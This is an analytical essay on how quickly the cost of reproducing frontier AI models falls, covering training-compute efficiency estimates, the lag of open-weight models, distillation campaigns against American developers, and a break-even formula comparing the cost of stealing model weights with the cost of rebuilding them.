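Another problem is that developers of closed models rarely disclose training computation. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less computation, but Scher left it out for lack of a good estimate. Including it might have made the line less steep. Shah thought that omissions like this would more often make the measured rate too low.

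The hardest objection to settle is that newer models save compute in training by using more at inference. Scher checked his trend on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that the tests cost $38 to run instead of $3.40, an increase of almost the same factor as the saving in training compute.

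Scher replied that running costs stay small next to the budgets of dangerous actors, and cited an experiment in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah answered that the models of 2025 were still far from capable of catastrophic tasks, and that running costs did matter for the work people paid for. Scher's reply seems right for someone with only a few harmful projects to carry out. The extra inference also gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025, after accounting for the additional tokens that newer models use. A fall of about threefold a year remains after they allow for competition and cheaper hardware.

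Shah had taken part in a rival study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues put many tests on one scale and estimated how much capability rises with computation among models built in the same way. They credited the rest of the rise to better methods. By this estimate, the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, with a range from 2 to 50. Their version of Scher's line-drawing gave about tenfold, with single estimates from 2 to 400, and they trusted it less. Scher objected that their preferred method rests on twelve models from three generations of Llama.

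Much of the difference between these estimates comes from which models they compare. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both slow and fast rates in the same data on 809 models. Across all the models, after adjusting for developer, the computation needed for a given score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year. Over roughly two years, the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score shrank 50-fold among ten major developers, or about 7-fold a year, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included, or about 90-fold a year.

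The rates differ because models vary so much in efficiency. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range uses computation 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A line through record-holders follows the most efficient models, some of which may do well on the test but poorly elsewhere. An ordinary team reproducing a model should expect a rate closer to the average, while a team that can copy the best recipe might do much better.

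### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Scher and Shah turned their disagreement into predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted it would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. He added that this measure would tend to overstate real catch-up.

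Nobody seems to have published a verdict, and the original terms can no longer be applied because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests that make up its index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B at 32 on version 4.1.1, while its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists the same model at 19 on version 4.3. A score of 65 from 2025 has no fixed equivalent on either version.

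DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and has since fallen to 100th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. Small models have also become very good. Willison noted that in August 2026 Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the index in use at the time, one point behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion weights.

A model with a small file can still take a lot of computation to train, because training computation grows with the number of weights the model uses per token and with the amount of text. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights per token. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8 27B on as much text as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model uses all its weights for every token, its training run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's did.

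Better candidates are Qwen3.6 35B A3B, at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP on the same assumption, and Qwen3.5-4B, at about 10²⁴. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp vs Qwen3.5-4B Comparison* lists Qwen3.5-4B at 76.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the DeepSeek model at 79.9%. The DeepSeek model also scores higher on a mathematics contest. On these rough numbers, models trained with four or five times less computation came close within a year. That reduction would fall at the upper end of Shah's interval if they had matched the older model. Some developer may have matched it with even less computation and not disclosed the figure.

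### How much of the fall can happen again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and a different team from the one that studied prices broke down the 2012–2023 trend experimentally. They trained small models, reversed individual improvements and measured how much extra computation it took to reach the same result. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but combining the improvements in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with other studies' estimates for what they had not tested, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found.

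They concluded that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. That advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 runs and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at the scale of 2023 runs. A 2022 correction to the rule for how much text to train a model of a given size on added another 3.7-fold, and all the remaining improvements added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

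Progress measured against the LSTM can therefore overstate how fast reproduction costs fall. If developers had adopted the Transformer and then invented nothing more, its measured lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year because training runs were growing, even though there would have been no progress over earlier Transformers. Someone who wants to reproduce Grok 4 cannot save anything by abandoning the LSTM, since xAI had already done so. Only methods and data that are new since Grok 4, or that xAI failed to use, make it cheaper to match.

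Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments below about 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the trend about five orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10²². Their account stops in 2023, and a later change could be of the same kind as the Transformer. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, such as Kimi K3's, with a twofold gain at any scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put the gain at 7-fold or even 20-fold and found that it grows with the size of the run.

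*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading, that researchers found methods that favour large training runs because everyone was building large runs. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for methods that help small ones. Such methods would matter a good deal to a reproducer with few chips, but this is a conjecture about research that few people have had reason to do.

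Byrnes draws a firmer conclusion from the same experiments. Allowing for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out, he thinks that improvements to the core algorithm since the Transformer and its correct tuning add up to perhaps tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year. He also doubts Amodei's 2025 guess that progress was running at about fourfold a year, because that would make 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds impossible to believe.

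Byrnes suspects Amodei of double counting. For example, a company's chips might do useful work 60% of the time, then only 40% after it buys more, because larger clusters are harder to coordinate. If engineers restore the share to 60%, Amodei might count that as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who has already counted all the new chips would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. He is also skeptical partly because he reads fourfold as a constant rate, but Amodei gave it as the current rate and said that the rate in 2020 was 1.68-fold.

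Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including distillation. Beren Millidge had already made that case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and an experiment now supports it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected if the two effects multiplied.

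Patel and Han warn that their runs are tiny. Carefully selecting text probably matters less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Many recipe improvements, however, mainly keep huge runs from breaking down, so a small experiment understates their value. The experiment also covers only pre-training, and they note that much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning.

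### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour, or roughly $43,000 in total. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since written nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training takes three hours on a machine with eight H100s and costs $73.

That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests how it might break down:

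| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that uses the chips more fully | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, Epoch's finding that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year. Byrnes chose plausible values for the others so that they multiply to the known total. The table therefore shows that his account is possible, but other splits would fit equally well. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on a large collection of educational text selected for quality, so better data plausibly accounts for a large share of the drop in cost.

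Excluding the hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The case is unusually solid because both runs happened and both prices are known. But the model was never expensive by the standards of this subject, and Karpathy knew exactly what he was trying to match. The case also includes none of the reasoning training that made later models capable.

### From FLOP to dollars

Almost all of these estimates count FLOP, but a reproducer pays in dollars, and the dollar cost falls faster because chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch's estimate that FLOP per dollar improves by 30% a year is on the cautious side, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement at about 50%. At those rates, if the FLOP needed falls 2.8-fold a year, the dollar cost falls 3.6- to 4.2-fold. This assumes that the reproducer can buy chips at market prices, which many Chinese companies can't.

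Spending on data slows the fall in the cost of reproducing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions on data, according to Ho, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning. When a developer gets more from each FLOP by paying experts to write training examples, part of the cost moves from compute to data. The public text that nanochat uses is free to everyone, but a newcomer would have to buy or imitate the private data behind a frontier model.

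The table applies the main estimates to a $490 million run, with chip prices and data spending left out.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Yearly fall | Cost one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | $310 million |
| nanochat, without hardware | One model matched after seven years | 1.9-fold | $250 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | $230 million |
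| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | $170 million |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average across 809 models | 3.4-fold | $140 million |
| Ho's best guess | Judgement, all of training | 10-fold | $49 million |
| Scher, median | Cheapest models at each level | 16-fold | $31 million |
| Scher, weighted mean | Cheapest models at each level | 57-fold | $9 million |

The lower rates leave out reinforcement learning, which Grok 4 used heavily, so they are probably too low for models like it. The highest rates track record-holding models on tests that developers try to do well on, so they are probably too high for most people who would attempt a reproduction. A rate between threefold and tenfold seems the most defensible for a competent company, though the evidence does not rule out a lower or higher one.

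Estimates in other recent work also vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that sources differ by an order of magnitude, and that this is the largest single uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

No account puts the rate near zero. Byrnes's 30% a year for core algorithms, combined with 30% a year for hardware and nothing for data, would still halve the cost of reproducing a model every 16 months. The upper end is much harder to estimate, and the uncertainty compounds. After two years, the first row of the table gives a cost of about $200 million and the last about $150,000. The second figure is hard to believe, since a rate that high cannot have lasted long. Ho points out that even a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times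 more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though their designs do not look nearly that different.

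## Retraining from public models and from a rival's outputs

Karpathy matched GPT-2 by training a model from scratch, but a developer that wants to catch up today rarely has to. It can download an open-weight model and pay only for further training, train on a stronger model's answers, or do both. In each case it builds on work that another company paid for.

### Starting from someone else's weights

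*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that want their own language model, allows a comparison between two models with 70 billion weights each. Swiss researchers trained Apertus-70B from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 million hours on Nvidia H200 chips. To make Meta's published Llama work better in Southeast Asian languages, the makers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B trained it on another 200 billion tokens, then on about 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. That took 76,000 chip-hours, about one seventy-ninth as many. At $2 per chip-hour, the first model cost about $12 million and the second about $150,000.

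The saving is this large because pre-training uses most of the computation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, timed each stage of training its open model *Olmo 3* (2025). The 32-billion-weight version took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Fine-tuning on worked examples took about two of those days, even with four settings tried in parallel. Post-training and repeated testing took a noticeable share of the total, but someone who starts from a published base model still avoids most of the cost.

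Further training can also be a big job. To make M1, MiniMax trained one of its earlier models on 7.5 trillion more tokens, then spent three weeks and about $530,000 on reinforcement learning. Spending $150,000 to train Llama on regional languages doesn't make it a frontier model. A follower's results depend on how good the published model was and on what the follower knows how to add.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

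The best-known figures for cheap training come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1 unsettled stock markets in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier model, V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in less than two months. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

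The R1 stage was much cheaper. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version, and then for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Producing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. That was 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1, about $5.9 million. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, anyone else who knew how could have started from V3 and paid only for the R1 stage.

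Neither figure covers the full cost of developing these models. DeepSeek's V3 total counts only the official run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Before R1, DeepSeek also ran experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. Both figures omit salaries, and the $2 rate covers the chips only for the hours of the run. If V3's run made up 9.6 to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, the range Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on computing alone. A follower who downloads V3 gets the results of that research without paying for it, while one who has only the published description must repeat at least some of it.

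Brundage argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's total cost was "definitely way higher" than the few million dollars assumed by people who cited the company as proof that weights were no longer worth guarding. He added that R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests, and that DeepSeek would itself one day train models costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He was right about the total cost, but the comparison with OpenAI supports his case less clearly. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek came fairly close to OpenAI's performance at a much lower cost, though it spent more than $5.6 million.

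DeepSeek has stayed fairly close to the leading closed models without catching up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 146.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, 153.7. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. In tests of hacking ability in mid-2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models that were some months old, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

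By late 2026 DeepSeek no longer led even the open-weight developers. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

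### The lag behind the frontier

The lag of open-weight models is the time they take to match a capability level that a closed model reached first. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its index had averaged four months since January. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months.

On narrower tests the lag is mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, and at about seven months for a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In its own hacking tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier measurements.

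*How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public test questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of R1. The private benchmarks probably measure the lag more accurately, since public questions leak into training data.

All of these lags are shorter than a year, so stolen weights may not stay ahead of public models for long. Someone who stole Grok 4 when xAI released it in July 2025, after a training run that cost about $490 million, would have been ahead of the public for less than seven months. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5 the following January. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's index against Grok 4's 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than an eightieth of the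 computation used for Grok 4. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions about chip speed and price, that run cost about $15 million.

Grok 4 is unusually easy to pass, since xAI used far more computation than its competitors seem to have needed. But Moonshot also passed OpenAI's GPT-5 with Kimi K2.6, about eight months after GPT-5 came out.

A stolen model that is a year old is therefore worth little to someone who wants general ability, because they can download one about as good. The same is true for many harmful uses. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, so an attacker who wants that ability doesn't need to steal a model. Guarding the weights of a released model typically delays the spread of its abilities by four to ten months, which gives defenders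 time to fix their software.

A year-old model keeps its value if its lead in some ability is much larger than average, or if its owner never released it and nobody has matched it. The lag also depends on companies continuing to release their models openly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that Alibaba shows signs of keeping more of its models closed, and that Meta, once the most vocal advocate of open weights, has wavered. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, old stolen weights would keep their value for longer.

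### Training on a stronger model's answers

In the strict sense, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the finished text and trains on that, which most people now also call distillation. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. The distiller can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, to invent tasks or grade the student's attempts.

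As Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee, the major companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, and Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil companies' models for research. The disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's models in breach of its terms.

The student's developer gains part of what the teacher learned in post-training, including from examples that the teacher's owner paid experts to write. It still has to pay for the teacher's answers, for training on them and, unless it starts from open weights, for the student's pre-training. The answers are the cheap part. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, the first amount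 would cost $60,000 and the second $1.5 million, or about 1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing.

How well the method works depends on the ability being tested and on the student's size, meaning the number of weights it uses for each token. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, so these students drew on the work of two companies. Ho compares four of them with R1 on AIME (a mathematics contest), MATH (a collection of competition problems) and GPQA.

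| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is within five points of its teacher on MATH but trails it by more than 22 points on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. The MATH result alone would wrongly suggest that distillation makes pre-training almost unnecessary.

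Ho guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. He says the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they come from, and people shown answers from both preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require remembering many facts. Ho also doubts that copying answers is enough to make a model reason well in many different settings. For that, a follower will probably still need to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

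### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax targeted Claude's coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted those and computer vision, and DeepSeek focused on reasoning, partly by having Claude grade answers against set criteria. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's heavy use is consistent with the high share of its research computing that went to final runs.

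DeepSeek's number of exchanges with Claude is small. If they were as long as MiniMax's seem to have been, about 7,700 tokens each, they totalled 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what Ho reports is needed to distil R1. But Claude may not have been DeepSeek's only teacher. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had been systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

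The American government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

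There is good evidence that several of these companies trained on American models' answers, since Anthropic traced some of the traffic to particular staff. The claim that distillation is the core of what they do is harder to accept. Billions of tokens is a lot of post-training data but a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training, which the companies still did themselves. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only weeks when Kimi K3 came out in July, so its answers can only have shaped the last stages of training.

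According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But all of these except some of the GPT-4 models came out after R1, and GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the list is weak evidence of how DeepSeek made the originals. Brundage wrote in 2025 that he had not seen conclusive evidence that R1 drew on o1, and the advisory doesn't provide it.

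NSA, CISA and FBI also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. Buying that data at ordinary token prices would have added little to DeepSeek's costs. But an American company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model that produced the data, and companies that copy a model this way don't include that expense in their accounts.

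Distillation can begin only after that spending, and only if the teacher's owner lets customers use the result. The owner can slow a distiller by limiting access or altering the answers it gives to suspicious accounts. The distiller also needs its own advanced chips to do much with the answers it collects. While MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic had not released that model, MiniMax would have had to keep learning from the old one.

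## When building a model becomes cheaper than stealing one

Reproducing a model gets cheaper every year, so building an equally good one will eventually cost less than stealing the original. After that, someone who wants the capability at the lowest price has no reason to steal the model.

### The break-even date

Let C be the cost of building a model when it comes out, T the theft cost, and g the factor by which the reproduction cost falls each year. After t years, reproducing the model costs C/gᵗ. If C is $500 million and g is 3, reproduction costs $167 million after one year and $56 million after two. Building is as cheap as stealing when C/gᵗ equals T, and solving for t gives

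t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The table assumes that C is $500 million, close to the estimate for Grok 4, and that the theft cost T is $50 million, a round number between RAND's ceilings of $10 million for an ordinary state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one. The last column replaces T with the budget of an actor who has only $5 million. The 3-fold rate comes from the study of 231 language models, the 10-fold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and the other two are MIRI's median and its rounded weighted mean.

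| Yearly fall in reproduction cost | Building costs $50 million after | Building costs $5 million after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The $50 million column shows when theft stops being cheaper than training. A rich state could have trained the model on the day it came out, so good security only raises what that state must pay, by $450 million at first and by less every month. The $5 million column applies to an actor who could afford neither theft nor training at release. If the developer's security holds and nobody publishes an equivalent model, guarding the weights delays this actor until reproduction fits its budget.

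Because the formula uses logarithms, the result is not very sensitive to errors in C and T. Doubling C or halving T delays break-even by 7.6 months at a 3-fold rate and 3.6 months at a 10-fold rate. The rate matters more, since going from 3-fold to 10-fold cuts every wait roughly in half.

If a state can steal the weights for $10 million, theft stays cheaper than building for 43 months at the 3-fold rate and 20 months at the 10-fold rate. If theft costs about $1 billion, as the Stuxnet operation reportedly did, building is cheaper from the first day. Brundage wants security good enough that stealing a model costs much more than recreating it, and thinks this is possible for the most important weights. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments guard them so heavily that a country that wants one does better to build it. But such security guards only against theft, and several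 countries have built their own bombs.

### A check against DeepSeek

One case allows a rough test of the formula. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. DeepSeek later trained V3 for a reported $5.6 million. Amodei estimated that training costs fall fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet by about as much as a twofold difference in training cost would produce, so he considered an eightfold cost difference normal.

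If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $40 million, the trend implies a cost of about $4 million to $5 million, slightly below what DeepSeek reported. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best. The test is weak because he guessed both the fourfold rate and the factor of two, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. But it shows that a rate of about fourfold can explain a reproduction that many people saw as a break with the past.

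### Running costs

The thief and the builder both have to pay for inference. If their models cost the same to run, inference doesn't change the cost gap between stealing and building. But a model built later is often cheaper to run. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much.

The British government's tests of hacking ability show the same pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. These figures exaggerate how much the open-weight models would save compared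 with running a stolen Claude, because a thief would not pay the profit included in Anthropic's prices.

Differences in running costs barely move the break-even date for someone with a hundred harmful tasks in mind, but they can matter a good deal for heavy use. Suppose a state would spend $200 million running the stolen model but only $100 million running one that it built later. At the 3-fold rate, break-even then comes after 13 months instead of 25. A later model can also cost more to run, as with the small Qwen model that was cheaper to train than its predecessor but more expensive to run.

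### What the formula leaves out

Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the computing bill but not salaries. If staff for a reproduction cost $20 million regardless of the date, matching a $50 million theft takes 31 months at the 3-fold rate. Salaries matter even more to the actor with $5 million. Twenty engineers paid $250,000 a year would use up that budget in a year and leave nothing for chips, so the actor would need volunteers, a much smaller team or someone else's model to start from.

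An outsider's costs also fall more slowly than the leading companies' because those companies now publish less about how they build their models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Improvements now reach outsiders mainly through departing employees, leaks and independent rediscovery.

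Some improvements, including the Transformer, also save less on small training runs than on large ones. A reproducer who has already cut a run from $500 million to $50 million may gain less from the next such improvement than a leader would, so the last tenfold reduction could take longer than the one before it. The waits in the $5 million column are therefore probably too short.

A developer who cannot buy advanced chips must pay more than the formula gives, or cannot build the model at all, so theft remains attractive to Chinese developers for longer than to American ones.

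The formula also compares the two routes on a single day, but an attacker can choose between stealing today and building later, which means going without the model in the meantime. Suppose the table's figures hold, building costs fall 10-fold a year, and the model is worth $2 million a month to the attacker. The cheapest plan without theft is then to wait 20 months and build the model for about $10 million. With the $40 million lost by waiting, the total is $50 million, the same as theft. An attacker who values the model at more than $2 million a month does better to steal it at once. That is a small sum for a government in a technological race, so the break-even date does not show how long such a government would hold off.

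The risk of failure has the opposite effect. If an operation costs $50 million and succeeds one time in four, the average cost per success is $200 million, and at the 10-fold rate, building a model becomes as cheap in less than five months. This assumes that the attacker can keep trying after a failure, and it leaves out the diplomatic consequences of being caught.

The biggest omission is that some capable models can be downloaded for free. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test, and most waits in the table are longer than that. In 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The longer waits in the table would therefore apply only if capable developers stopped publishing their weights. Until then, small actors get most capabilities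 well before they could afford to train them.

### Old models get cheaper while new ones get dearer

The cost gap for a fixed capability shrinks every year, but the gap for the newest model can grow at the same time. Amodei explains that when a company finds a way to get the same result for half the money, it does not usually halve its budget. A smarter model is worth so much that the company spends the savings, and more, on a larger training run.

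The table below follows a $500 million model for two years. It assumes that leading developers continue the long-run trend of multiplying their spending on a single training run by 2.4 each year, though there is too little evidence to tell whether they have done so in 2026.

| Years after release | Reproducing the original, 3-fold fall | Reproducing the original, 10-fold fall | Building the newest model |
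|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $167 million | $50 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $5 million | $2.9 billion |

If theft still costs $50 million and the cost of building an equivalent model falls 3-fold a year, stealing the original saves $450 million at release but only $6 million two years later. Stealing the newest model at that point saves more than $2.8 billion. Each new model also takes longer to reach break-even, when building an equivalent costs no more than stealing it. That takes 25 months for the original, 35 for the $1.2 billion model and 44 for the $2.9 billion model.

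### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues described this pattern in general terms. They write a model's performance p as a function of training computation, which is itself a function of the money invested, i. This gives p = f(i), where f depends on everything that determines how much performance a dollar buys, from chip prices to algorithms. As chips and methods improve, f(i) rises at every level of investment.

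On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves up and to the left, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. The break-even formula is a special case of this effect in which the cost falls at a constant rate. The performance effect is that a fixed investment produces higher performance, which benefits the largest investor along with everyone else. If the cost falls 3-fold each year, a company that spends $500 million on a training run two years from now gets a model that would cost $4.5 billion to train today.

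Their example has three actors with constant budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The investor can after the first improvement, the company can after the next, and eventually the individual can too. By then the two richer actors have moved on to models the individual cannot match.

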